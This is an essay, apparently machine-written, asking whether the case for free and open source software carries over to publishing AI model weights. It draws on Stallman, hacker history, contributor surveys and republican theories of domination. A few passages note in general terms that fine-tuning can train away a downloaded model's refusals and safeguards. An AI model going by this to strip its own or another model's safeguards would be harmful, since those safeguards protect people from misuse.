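# Whether the moral authority of open source rests on software freedom, and whether it transfers to trained AI models

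## Free software, open source and trained models: the terms of the question

Open source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and share. Programmers have long treated publishing code as a good deed, and many view withholding it with suspicion. Companies now also publish trained AI models as files that anyone can download, and much of the praise and suspicion has carried over. What gives the norm of publishing source code its moral authority, and does that authority extend to the release of trained models?

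A norm has moral authority when it gives people reasons to follow it that don't depend on custom or their own advantage. A firm may publish code to attract engineers, and a programmer may publish because colleagues expect it. Neither reason applies to someone who needs no engineers and doesn't mind colleagues' disapproval. If that person still ought to publish, there must be another reason, perhaps that users deserve control over the programs they run, that sharing benefits society, or that code improves when many people can inspect it. One of these reasons may hold for trained models even if another doesn't.

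### Source code, licences and the four freedoms

Programmers write source code in languages that Richard Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, compares to a mixture of English and algebra. Computers generally run a translation of it called the executable, a series of numbers that people find extremely hard to understand. Who can change a program therefore depends on who has its source code. Suppose an accounting program sends a shop's sales figures to the program's maker. A competent programmer with the source code can find the lines responsible and delete them, but a shop that has only the executable may never learn that its figures are being sent.

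The author of a program normally holds its copyright, and other people generally need the author's permission to copy, alter or distribute the program. A licence gives that permission and sets any conditions. An author can therefore publish source code and still forbid others to change or share it. Programmers call such code "source available".

Free software gives users much more. The term comes from the movement that Stallman started in 1983, whose members set out to write a complete operating system, GNU, that users could control. The GNU Project, in *What is Free Software?*, counts a program as free only if its users have four freedoms:

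- to run the program as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0);
- to study how it works and change it (freedom 1);
- to share copies (freedom 2);
- to share copies of their changed versions (freedom 3).

The numbering starts at zero because the project added the freedom to run the program to an earlier list of three, having decided that it was more basic than the rest. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so anyone may sell copies of a free program. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, which the project defines as the preferred form of the program for making changes.

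Freedom 0 allows any person or organisation to run a program for any purpose, including one the developer dislikes. The developer doesn't have to write a program that serves every purpose. The GNU Project still counts a program as free if it rejects certain inputs, because users who dislike the restriction can remove it and share the result. Many AI models decline certain requests. If such a model were free in the same sense, its users could lawfully remove its safeguards and share the altered version.

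An author could make a program free by giving up the copyright. But then, as the GNU Project explains in *What is Copyleft?*, a company could alter the program and sell the altered version under its own restrictions, and its customers would have none of the freedoms. Copyleft prevents this. The author keeps the copyright and grants everyone the four freedoms on the condition that anyone who distributes the program or a version of it passes on the same freedoms. The GNU General Public License is the project's own copyleft licence. The project recommends copyleft but also regards free software without it as ethical.

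Part of the free software community split off in 1998 under the name "open source", which covers nearly the same programs as "free software". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten conditions for software distribution terms. Authors must, for example, supply the source code and let others modify and redistribute the program. The fifth and sixth conditions forbid discrimination against persons or groups and against "fields of endeavor", so a licence may not prohibit using the program in a business or for genetic research. A licence that allowed every use except weapons design would fail the sixth condition and also violate freedom 0.

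The two groups reject such use restrictions for different reasons. The Open Source Initiative wants the widest possible pool of contributors, and it wrote the sixth condition mainly to bring in commercial users. Stallman holds that users deserve control of their programs, whether or not they contribute anything. Anyone defending use restrictions for AI models has to answer both arguments, and a good answer to the Initiative's may not answer Stallman's.

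### How a trained model differs from a program

A language model's behaviour comes from training, not from rules written out line by line. Its developers start with a very large formula containing many adjustable numbers, initially set at random. A training program feeds in a passage of text, compares the formula's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these steps, the predictions are good enough to produce fluent prose and working code. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on scores for good and bad results, to teach it to follow instructions, work through long tasks and decline some requests.

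The finished numbers are the weights, and they determine how the model behaves. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Someone who opens the file finds nothing that resembles instructions, and in that respect weights look like an executable. But an executable comes from a text that somebody wrote. Weights come out of code and data together, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, and people disagree about what, if anything, counts as a model's source. (A separate program loads the weights and does the arithmetic. That program is ordinary software, so the old arguments apply to it without adjustment.)

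Weights also differ from an executable in that outsiders can usefully change them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, usually far fewer than the original developer used and at a small fraction of the cost. A law firm could fine-tune a model on its own letters so that drafts come out in the house style, and somebody else could use the same method to train away the model's refusals. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Simon Hedlin (2026) argues for more American releases but grants that users can often remove a model's guardrails easily.

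How much of this an outsider can do depends on how the developer offers the model. Users reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, so the provider can log requests, block a customer, alter the model overnight or withdraw it. Once people have the weights, the developer can do none of these things to their copies. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model, through its apps and a programming interface, and then put the weights online in November 2026. Paris and colleagues count autonomy and privacy among the benefits of downloading, but Hedlin points out that a developer who discovers a danger after release cannot recall the model.

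Some downloadable models are far too large for a personal computer's memory. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per number. Some smaller models run on personal devices, but many users of the largest models rent time from a company that runs the published weights on its own machines. These users still depend on someone else's server, but they can move to another company and keep the same model.

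An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence says about use and whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. The label "open source AI" is contested. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires developers to release the weights, the code and information about the training data, but not all of the data itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition calls for.

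In late 2026, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months in general capability. Most of the strongest come from Chinese developers, among them Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of about three. These figures may understate the gap, because developers can tune models for public tests. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a public coding test,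 74.2 to 71.3, but lost by 65.4 to 85.3 on software tasks that Amazon keeps out of training, a result the company had little reason to invent. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, likewise put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. For many buyers the remaining gap matters less than price. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users.

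### Permitted, praiseworthy, required

People who argue about release often conflate three claims. The first is that release is permitted, so publishing is not wrong. The second is that release is praiseworthy, but nobody has grounds to complain if it doesn't happen. The third and most demanding is that release is required, so withholding is wrong. Outside computing, for example, painting one's fence is permitted. Giving a kidney to a stranger is praiseworthy, but most people would say that nobody has to do it. Repaying a debt is required and earns little praise.

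The common attitude to source code combines the last two. People admire those who publish it, which suggests that publishing is more than they had to do, but are suspicious of those who withhold it, which suggests that withholding it is a failure of duty. In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman objects to calling source code a "gift" to humanity because treating publication as a special good deed presumes that distributing programs without their source code is legitimate, which he denies.

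Stallman holds that anyone who distributes a program must give the four freedoms with every copy, and that withholding those freedoms mistreats the recipients. This is narrower than the slogan that all software must be free, because it obliges nobody to distribute a program. Releasing a useful program is praiseworthy, he says, but someone who writes one and uses it privately wrongs nobody and only misses an opportunity to do good.

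Applied to models instead of programs, this standard is less sweeping than many advocates of open release would like. By this standard, a laboratory does wrong if it lets people download weights under a licence that bars certain uses, but not if it keeps its model for internal use. A company that only hosts its model distributes no copies, so a duty about copies does not apply to it. Stallman condemns much hosting too, but on the separate ground that the server's operator controls users' computing.

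Evidence about releases also bears on the three claims in different ways. Proof that a model helped millions of people would support praise for its developer, but on its own it would not show that the developer had owed them the model. Proof that a release would help people injure strangers would weaken the claim that the release is permissible, and if it is not permissible, it is neither praiseworthy nor a duty. Legal arguments need separate treatment because the law permits many wrongs. Hedlin urges the United States not to ban open-weight models and to pay companies to develop them. This is an argument about national policy, and one can accept all of it and still think that no particular company has a duty to publish anything.

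### The test of transfer

An argument for free programs transfers to models if its premises stay true when "model" replaces "program". The test has three steps: write the premises down, make the replacement, and check each premise. A short argument from the GNU Project's statement of its philosophy shows how this works. Software, unlike chairs or sandwiches, is easy to copy and to change; that ease is why software is useful; and so users, and not only developers, should be free to take advantage of it. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

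1. People who have a program can copy it at almost no cost.
2. People who have its source code can change it without great difficulty.
3. Software is useful because people can copy and change it.
4. If a thing is useful for that reason, all its users should be free to copy and change it.

The first premise holds for weights, since copying the file is cheap even where running the copy is expensive. The second holds in part. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour at modest cost, but nobody can find and correct the line that causes a particular mistake. The third is weaker for models, because a hosted model that users can neither copy nor alter may still be extremely useful to them. However, the House Homeland Security Committee lists customisation among the reasons companies adopt open-weight models. The fourth is a moral premise and the hardest to check. It seems safe for a text editor,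 because one person's use of an altered copy rarely hurts anyone else. It needs further defence for a model that could help a stranger break into a hospital's computers.

The test works only on premises that somebody has written down, but people arguing about software often rely on facts that seem too obvious to mention. One is that people who have a program's source code can usually rebuild the program. Paris and colleagues observe that this is not true of the most capable models, because few organisations could afford to reproduce one even if they had the code and the knowledge. Another is that misuse was a minor worry for most software, whereas Paris and colleagues describe it as a central risk of openly released models.

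Even if the case for free software fails when applied to models, releasing them may still be right for reasons that programmers never needed, such as the fear that a handful of companies will control a technology on which everyone else depends. An argument for free software can also apply fully to models and still be outweighed by an objection that did not arise for software.

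## Why sharing source code became a moral norm among programmers

Programmers shared code for decades before anyone called it a duty. Stallman said in *GNU & The Free Software Foundation* (2004) that people began sharing programs as soon as there were two computers of the same model. This habit needed no moral justification until companies and universities stopped sharing, and the programmers who had relied on it had to explain what was wrong with that.

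### The AI Lab and the Xerox printer

In the 1970s Stallman worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose programmers had written their entire operating system themselves. Anyone could look at it, take a copy and do what they liked with it. Nobody had to fight for this arrangement, Stallman recalled in *Free Software* (2001): "there was free software, but there was no free software movement." Communities that shared software were already rare by then, he added, and a lab that shared an entire operating system of its own was an extreme case. Companies had reasons of their own to go along. According to the biography of Stallman that O'Reilly published, most of them supplied source code as a courtesy, and they could put the improvements that hackers made into their next commercial version. ("Hacker" here means an enthusiastic and inventive programmer, not a criminal.)

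Around 1977 Xerox gave the lab a printer that ran on free software. The lab's programmers modified it to message everyone waiting for a printout whenever the paper jammed. Xerox later gave them a faster machine, one of the first laser printers, but supplied its software only as an executable, so the programmers could not add the same feature. Stallman writes in *Why Software Should Be Free* that the new printer often stayed jammed for an hour because nobody knew about it.

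Stallman then heard that somebody at Carnegie Mellon University had the source code. He went to the man's office and asked for a copy, but the man refused because he had signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract to keep the code secret. Stallman was so angry that he walked out. On reflection, he decided that the man had betrayed his colleagues at MIT and nearly everyone else, because he had promised not to share the code with any of them. When a company later offered Stallman software on the same terms, he turned it down.

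Stallman saw the jammed printer as a wrong, not just a nuisance, because a colleague could easily have helped but had promised not to. From the start, the principle he drew from this was limited to "generally useful technical information", so he would still keep a friend's secrets about a love affair. He also said he would have agreed to withhold useful information from a hated enemy, but he objected to treating strangers that way when they had done him no harm.

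The lab's community soon broke up. In 1981 a spin-off company, Symbolics, hired nearly all of its programmers, and a year later the administrators chose a nonfree operating system for the lab's new computer, according to the GNU Project's history. Stallman (1983), in *Why Programs Should be Shared*, complained that five years earlier people could count on the leading university laboratories to share any useful program, and that the same universities now sold everything. He wanted to bring back a "climate of opinion" in which a university wouldn't dare sell its programs. By then he was describing a norm, a rule that people keep partly because others will think badly of them if they don't. This message is better evidence of the norm than his later speeches, because he wrote it before he had a movement to defend.

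### Gates and the opposite rule

The people who bought the first home computers also copied programs freely, and Bill Gates told them this was wrong. His company had written a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair, a computer sold to hobbyists as a kit for $397. Borchers notes in *Bill Gates' open letter to hobbyists* that the machine was useless without such software. In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, Gates (1976) complained that fewer than one in ten Altair owners had paid for BASIC and that the royalties came to less than $2 for each hour of work. He called the copying theft and wanted clubs to throw out anyone who resold copies. He asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing, and what hobbyist could put three man-years into a program and then give it away.

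The letter contains a claim about fairness, that people who write software deserve payment from those who use it, and a prediction, that without payment nobody will write good software. The prediction did badly. By the early 2000s free software was overtaking commercial rivals in web browsers, servers and databases, according to *When Hackers Were Heroes*, a critical history of the hackers' reputation in Communications of the ACM. The claim about fairness is harder to test. The success of programs that their authors chose to give away doesn't refute it, because the hobbyists were copying a finished product against its authors' wishes. Somebody could think such copying wrong and still think that programmers ought to publish their own code.

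### Putting the rule into words

The journalist Steven Levy gave the older habit a name, the hacker ethic, in a book of 1984. Its opening chapters, available as Project Gutenberg's *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution*, describe a dozen or so enthusiasts who gathered around an MIT computer called the TX-0 in the late 1950s. Levy attributes six beliefs to them:

- access to computers should be unlimited;
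- all information should be free;
- people should mistrust authority and promote decentralisation;
- hackers should judge one another by their hacking, and not by degrees, age, race or position;
- people can create art and beauty on a computer;
- computers can change life for the better.

The second belief had a practical basis. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so its users wrote their own tools and kept them in a drawer beside the machine. Anyone could take the best version and improve it, and nobody had to rewrite a program that someone else had already written.

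Levy reports that the hackers silently agreed on the six beliefs and issued no manifestos, so the wording is his own, written a quarter of a century later. Communications of the ACM points out that his book also spread the ethic to many people who never set foot in MIT. The book therefore helped create the norm it described. The hackers could despise commerce because they were spending other people's money, while Gates could not because he wanted to pay programmers out of sales. MIT happened to have a couple of surplus machines for the hackers to use, and the Department of Defense paid for the AI Lab.

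Stallman turned the habit into an explicit duty. In the GNU Manifesto of 1985, which a Red Hat presentation quotes, he appealed to the golden rule: if he likes a program, "I must share it with other people who like it". Levy's hackers had shared because it was useful and everyone around them did, but Stallman held that a programmer must share even where nobody else does. He made his fuller arguments, about users' control and the social harm of restricting copies, in other essays.

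Stallman also borrowed from an older norm. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described communal ownership as a rule of science, under which findings belong to the whole community, discoverers keep only the credit, and secrecy is a violation. Stallman applied this rule to computing in his 1983 message, writing that sharing software is "the form that scientific cooperation takes" in that field. The comparison works well for a university laboratory, and Stallman strengthened it by pointing out that the government had usually paid for the programs that universities were now selling. It works less well for a company like Gates's, which wrote programs to sell and didn't claim to be doing science. Merton's rule covers what scientists owe one another, so extending it to all programmers requires showing that programming is enough like science, or finding another reason why programmers should share.

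### Gifts, job applications and politics

Other writers asked why people would follow such a rule when they seemed to give up so much by doing so. Eric Raymond, a programmer and one of the founders of the open source movement, answered in the late 1990s that hackers live in a gift culture. Where people already have plenty of what they need (for hackers, computers, disk space and network connections), they can't gain much standing by owning things, so they compete for it by giving things away. An episode in Levy's book fits this well. The TX-0 hackers had been competing to write the shortest program for converting binary numbers to decimal and were stuck at about fifty instructions. A quiet hacker named Jenson got it down to forty-six. He shared this useful program by posting it on a bulletin board, and the others stared at it in awe.

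*Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) summarises the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2002) as arguing that programmers contribute to open source when the benefits exceed the costs. Some benefits are immediate, such as a salary or a program that the contributor needs. Others come later, as contributors improve their skills and show their ability to employers, who can read the published code.

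The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, who did fieldwork among free software developers, found that many of them thought of writing and sharing code as a kind of free speech. This gave a political meaning to work that looks merely technical from outside. *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls* (Coleman, 2012) treats the hacker ethic as shorthand for a mixture of commitments, including freedom of information and mistrust of authority.

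The signalling account gives a programmer a reason to publish but no reason to mind when others don't. If anything, a job-seeker's code stands out more when rivals keep theirs hidden. The gift-culture account explains a little more, because a group that trades in gifts will think less of a member who takes and never gives. That would explain disapproval of fellow hackers, but Stallman's followers also disapprove of companies that never joined the exchange. Only a belief about what programmers owe to people in general explains that. Coleman's account is the most useful here, though it leaves open whether the belief is true.

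### What contributors report

Lakhani and Wolf surveyed developers on SourceForge, then a leading site for open source projects, about why they contributed to a particular project. They left out projects still at the planning or "pre-alpha" stage, which typically had no code yet. The first round, in October 2001, went to developers on a random tenth of the projects past that stage but not yet mature. The second, in April 2002, went to developers on mature projects. Both rounds covered only projects with more than one developer. About a third of those invited replied, which gave 684 usable responses from 287 projects. Nearly all the respondents were men, and their average age was 30. Each could choose up to three reasons for contributing.

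| Reason for contributing | All (%) | Volunteers (%) | Paid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Needs the software for work | 33.8 | 19.3 | 55.7 |
| Believes that source code should be open | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Needs the software outside work | 29.7 | 37.0 | 18.9 |
| Feels an obligation because they use such software | 28.6 | 29.6 | 26.9 |
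| Likes working with the team | 20.3 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| To enhance professional status | 17.5 | 13.9 | 22.8 |
| Dislikes proprietary software and wants to defeat it | 11.3 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| To enhance reputation among other contributors | 11.0 | 12.0 | 9.5 |

Reputation comes last, but this may not count heavily against Raymond's account, because he observed that hackers frown on open displays of ego. They may therefore be slow to admit this motive, even to themselves. Lakhani and Wolf also found that people who cared about their reputation put in more hours, though the effect was only about a third as large as that of feeling creative. Lerner and Tirole's theory fits the findings better than the low figure for professional status suggests, because it also counts learning and the need for the software as benefits.

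In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, a third of respondents said they contributed because source code should be open. The share was about the same among volunteers as among paid contributors, who made up roughly 40 percent of the sample, so being paid doesn't seem to weaken conviction. But conviction was rarely the main motive. When Lakhani and Wolf grouped respondents by motive, only 19 percent fell into the group that acted mainly from obligation and principle. Lakhani and Wolf also asked people why they themselves contributed, and a person can contribute on principle without thinking it wrong for others to keep their code secret.

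In 2020, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues put many of the same questions to 242 contributors, recruited mostly through social media and personal contacts (*The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, 2021). Because the two surveys measured motives differently, the researchers compared rankings rather than percentages. Among the motives that both surveys covered, reputation rose from tenth place to fifth and working with the team from seventh to third, while needing the software for work fell from third to seventh. The belief that source code should be open barely moved, from fourth to third, and 80 percent of respondents agreed that they contributed partly because of it. Far fewer wanted to defeat proprietary software, which ranked eighteenth of 21 motives. Many contributors seem to hold openness as an ideal without sharing Stallman's hostility to those who reject it. In the terms used earlier, they seem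 to find publishing source code praiseworthy, but it's much less clear that they think it is required.

People also seem more likely to cite principle as a reason for starting to contribute than for continuing. When Gerosa and colleagues asked an open question about why people had started, 28 gave reasons of principle, but only 19 did when asked why they had continued. Mentions of altruism rose from 39 to 58 between the two questions. These numbers are small, and the sample was not random.

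A newer survey can't show whether conviction has faded since, because belief in openness was not among the seven motives it offered respondents. In *What Motivates Whom?*, Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 208 software practitioners, 85 of whom had never contributed to an open source project. Learning was the most common motive among these newcomers. Among experienced contributors, 70 percent of those aged 18 to 24 rated career advancement highly, compared with 34 percent of those aged 35 and over.

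People who build open language models give a similar mixture of reasons. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, whose aims included widening access to AI, promoting open science and serving languages that other models neglect. Companies can be more open about their own interests. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg explaining that Meta released its Llama models to build an ecosystem, because wider use would help improve Llama.

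### The conditions that made sharing easy

Whatever their motives, programmers developed the norm in unusually favourable circumstances. Four of these matter most for the comparison with models.

- **Copies cost almost nothing.** Someone who gave a program away still had it. Gates could complain of lost sales, but the TX-0 hackers had no sales to lose.
- **Users were often programmers.** The person who took a tool from the drawer might return it improved, so sharing paid the giver back. This is less true of models. Linåker and colleagues cite research on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, which found that most people there treat a model as a tool and ask for help or documentation, and that few improve the model itself.
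- **People could read changes and reverse them.** A programmer who received an altered program could compare it with the old one line by line, reject a bad change and go back. People can go back to an old file of weights too, but comparing it with the new one doesn't reveal what the new one will do differently.
- **One program could do limited harm.** A faulty text editor might lose an afternoon's work. There were exceptions, and in 1988 a single program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. But programmers rarely had to ask whether a stranger might injure someone with the code they published.

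The last condition helps explain why Stallman's exception for enemies never troubled him in practice. Publishing a program gives it to everyone, including enemies, but that hardly matters when the program is a printer driver or a text editor.

The hackers also used machines that somebody else paid for, and their programs were small enough for a few people to finish. Gates thought it impossible to give away three man-years of work. Many volunteers have since given more, but no group of volunteers could pay to train one of today's leading models with their own money.

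### Does the history justify the norm?

The long and successful history of sharing is evidence about consequences, since it shows that people will write and maintain large programs that anyone may copy, which Gates doubted. It doesn't show that anyone owes their code to anyone else, though defenders of open release sometimes cite it as if it settled the matter. The rule that Gates defended has a long and profitable history too, and since the two rules conflict, a successful history can't be enough to justify a rule. Stallman agrees in *Why Software Should Be Free* that current practice may suggest answers but doesn't decide the question.

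Sharing code can bring programmers jobs and admiration, and sceptics can use this to dismiss their praise of sharing. But self-interest only makes programmers' conviction weaker evidence that sharing is right. It doesn't refute their arguments. Suppose all the locksmiths in a town sincerely believe that every door needs three locks. They would probably believe this whether or not it was true, so their agreement is weak evidence. But if one of them produces figures on burglary, we have to look at the figures, whatever his reasons for collecting them. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. Even programmers' conviction should lose only a little weight, since paid and unpaid contributors in Lakhani and Wolf's survey were about equally likely to cite the belief that source code should be open.

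The history helps show where the norm fits. Programmers learned to be suspicious of secrecy in cases where publishing was cheap and hurt almost nobody. When they feel the same suspicion towards a company that keeps its model's weights to itself, the feeling alone is weak evidence that the company is doing wrong. Similarly, someone who moves to a large city from a village where everybody knows each other and leaves their doors open may still feel insulted by locked doors, but can no longer infer much about their neighbours from that feeling.

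The company may still be doing wrong, and to find out we have to examine the reasons for the suspicion. Some of them depend on the old conditions. Stallman's anger at the man from Carnegie Mellon made sense partly because the printer's source code could hurt no one, and his anger would be harder to share if the code had been dangerous. Stallman also objected that he and his colleagues depended on a machine whose behaviour they were not allowed to change. They would have been just as helpless if its software had been dangerous.

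## The argument that users must control the programs they run

Stallman and his colleagues at MIT depended on a printer they couldn't change. Stallman later turned that complaint into a general argument about freedom, which applies to programs that work perfectly as well as to printers that jam. He doesn't set out the steps formally, but they are roughly these:

1. To be free is to have control over your own life.
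2. People carry out many of the activities of their lives with programs, so their freedom depends on controlling those programs.
3. If the users of a program don't control it, its developer does, and the developer then has power over them.
4. Users control a program only if they have all four freedoms.
5. It is unjust to hold this kind of power over people, however one uses it.
6. Therefore, anyone who distributes a program without the four freedoms treats its users unjustly.

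The argument's moral force depends mainly on premise 5, that the power is unjust however one uses it, but Stallman barely defends this premise. He says that the developer's power is "unjust in itself" and that it also tempts developers to mistreat users in other ways. As evidence of the temptation, he cites a directory that listed around 600 malicious functions in proprietary programs in April 2023. The directory shows that the temptation is real, but not how common abuse is. Even a complete count wouldn't establish premise 5, because the premise also applies to developers who never abuse anyone.

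The argument combines two complaints, that users lack control and that somebody else has power over them. Usually both are true, but not always. Suppose a dentist keeps her appointments in a program whose maker went bankrupt years ago, on a computer with no internet connection, and nobody can find the source code. She can't change the program, but no one else has power over her through it. Premise 3 is true only if there is a developer who can still affect users, for instance by changing the program or refusing to fix it. Many developers can do much more. Stallman's examples include Amazon's Kindle, which has a back door that can erase books, and the Windows version of Google Chrome, which can be changed remotely without the user's permission.

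### Individual and collective control

Freedoms 0 and 1, to run a program and to change it, give each user what Stallman calls individual control. Freedoms 2 and 3, to share copies of the original and of changed versions, let any group of users exercise collective control. In the earlier example, a shop's accounting program sends its sales figures to the program's maker. If the shopkeeper can program and has only the first two freedoms, she can delete the code that does this from her own copy, but every other shopkeeper has to solve the problem separately. If she has all four, she can give the repaired version to the others, including those who can't program.

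Collective control of a free program doesn't let a majority force a change on a user who prefers the old version, because she may go on running and altering her own copy. The programmers who maintain the program can ignore her requests, but they can't take away her copy. In this respect free software avoids a problem that Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, finds in popular government. He argues that citizens need enough power to resist their government, but that citizens with that much power can also dominate any individual among them.

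This may be little help to someone who can't maintain a copy alone. *Free and open source software as non liberatory technology* criticises the free software movement for neglecting the collective by understanding freedom as individual autonomy, and for a culture that allows widespread sexual misconduct. A woman who leaves a project because of harassment still has all four freedoms, but she has lost most of her influence over how the program develops.

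Even if users need the four freedoms to control a program, a licence can grant those freedoms without giving users control. Hill, in *Freedom for Users, Not for Software*, describes the TiVo, an early digital video recorder that ran on free software. The company published the source code, as the licence required, but used encryption to make the device reject any version the company hadn't approved. Owners could study and change the software but couldn't run their changed version on the machine they had bought. Hill concludes that the movement should aim for free users, not merely free software.

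### Power that nobody abuses

Philosophers in the republican tradition of political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome, have defended something close to premise 5 for other reasons. The tradition's best-known living defender is Philip Pettit. Republicans hold that a slave is unfree because his master may beat him at any time, whether or not he ever does. They think the common idea of freedom as being left alone has plainly wrong implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose master is kind and rarely interferes with them. If freedom were only the absence of interference, these slaves would be largely free, and a slave who learned to keep his master in a good mood would become freer as the beatings grew rarer.

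Republican political theorists call this condition domination. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit writes that a person subject to another's power is unfree "even before any actual interference occurs".

Stallman's essay doesn't mention Pettit, but its argument closely resembles his. *Against Software Tyranny*, by the free software organisation FSFLA, comes even closer, contrasting "abolitionists of software tyranny" with the open source movement's "proponents of enlightened despotism". If freedom were only the absence of interference, a customer whose books Amazon never erased would have lost none. On the republican view, she still lacks some freedom because she keeps her library only by the company's permission, which gives Stallman a reason to object even to developers who behave well.

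However, it doesn't fully support his conclusion. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to technology companies, quotes Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices the other can make. Each part of this definition is a matter of degree. A company that can rewrite a phone's operating system overnight has a great capacity to interfere, while the maker of an offline chess program has almost none. A company that would face heavy fines for erasing books can't erase them with impunity. A phone also affects many more of its owner's choices than a chess program does.

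Stallman, by contrast, considers a program unjust if it lacks even one of the four freedoms. He partly concedes that degree matters when he says that people deserve control "all the more so" over programs they use for something important. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky argue in *Free, Source-Code-Available, or Proprietary* that different categories of software raise different ethical concerns, and the republican account supports this view.

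Republicans also accept several remedies for domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit and others want either to curb the master's power or to make people less dependent on him. They disagree about how much curbing is enough. Some think the power only has to be controlled by effective, publicly known rules, in which case a strict law against spying and remote deletion might make much proprietary software acceptable. Others hold that the people subject to the power must control it themselves, which is nearer to Stallman's position. But even this doesn't always require the four freedoms. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can frustrate her wishes without dominating her, because he acts on her instructions. A business that hires a contractor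 to lock down its computers is in much the same position.

Stallman therefore needs a reason to think that laws and contracts are not enough, and Chopra and Dexter (2007) supply one in *Introduction to Decoding Liberation*. In the past, they write, whoever controlled the hardware controlled the technology, and hardware was so expensive that states and corporations controlled nearly all of it. Software separated control of the technology from control of the hardware, so that people could easily copy and share it, and they see proprietary software as an attempt to take that control back. They object particularly to opaque power. People can read a bad law and protest against it, but they may never learn that a program is secretly working against them.

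Secrecy also makes laws against abuse harder to enforce. But a law could let inspectors see source code without releasing it to everyone. And secrecy is a much better reason to let people study a program than to let them hand out copies.

In *The ethics of free software licensing* (2005), a summary of their book's chapter on ethics, Chopra and Dexter conclude that copyleft is morally superior to other kinds of licence. They report that Stallman, who invented copyleft, found them too harsh on the BSD licence, which lets a company turn a free program into a proprietary one. His argument explains why he was milder. An author who uses the BSD licence gives the four freedoms to everyone who gets the program from her. If a company later sells a proprietary version, the company, not the author, mistreats the buyers.

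Some philosophers doubt that domination is a separate wrong. They think complaints about it are really about how likely people are to suffer interference. If so, a developer with a long record of restraint, and good reasons to continue, wrongs its users very little. Republicans reply that a reliably kind master is still a master. That reply is hard to resist in the case of slavery, but it applies less clearly to a photo editor, because most people can stop using one, while a slave can't leave.

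### Rival suppliers and users who cannot program

If users can easily move to a rival's program, the developer has less power over them. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets, not merely tolerate them. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* rejects this kind of defence on the grounds that "a choice of masters is not freedom."

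Developers have much less power over users who can stop using their programs, but users often can't. A firm may have ten years of records in a format that only one program can read. Stallman points out that a person who used Skype's program needed the people she called to use it too, so leaving it meant persuading all of them to leave. Competition also does little to prevent abuses that customers can't detect.

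The GNU Project's slogan raises a difficulty for free software too, because few of the people who use software program regularly, as the project acknowledges. The freedom to change source code may seem almost useless to the rest. Stallman, in *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, says that users deserve to be able to hire their favourite programmer when a program breaks. This is a good answer, because people can value a choice of repairer even when they can't do the repair themselves. Few people can repair a boiler, but most would object to one that only the manufacturer was allowed to open. They would probably pay more for repairs and couldn't get an independent opinion about what was wrong. Users who never hire anyone can still benefit from changes that other people pay for.

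Stallman asks for four freedoms and not just two because most people can't program, the same fact that is raised as an objection to his argument. Those people need versions that someone else has repaired, which is largely why the right to share changed versions matters. A skilled user could control her own copy without that right, so it would be hard to justify if only individual control mattered.

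But relying on other people's help is still dependence. According to *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023), software has become so complex that non-experts often can't even build and install an open source program from its source code. They depend on its developers and on the experts who package it. *freedoms-for-who, revisited briefly* calls the four freedoms "extremely developer-focused" and observes that businesses very rarely modify open source software. They mostly choose existing components and combine them.

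The typical user of a free program has also chosen whom to depend on, but none of these people has an exclusive right to change the program. If the maintainers fill it with advertising, somebody else can remove the advertising and publish a clean version, and she can probably switch without losing her files. Free software makes other people's power easier to escape, which is valuable, but Stallman makes the stronger claim that users either control a program or are controlled by it.

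### Users who agree to the terms

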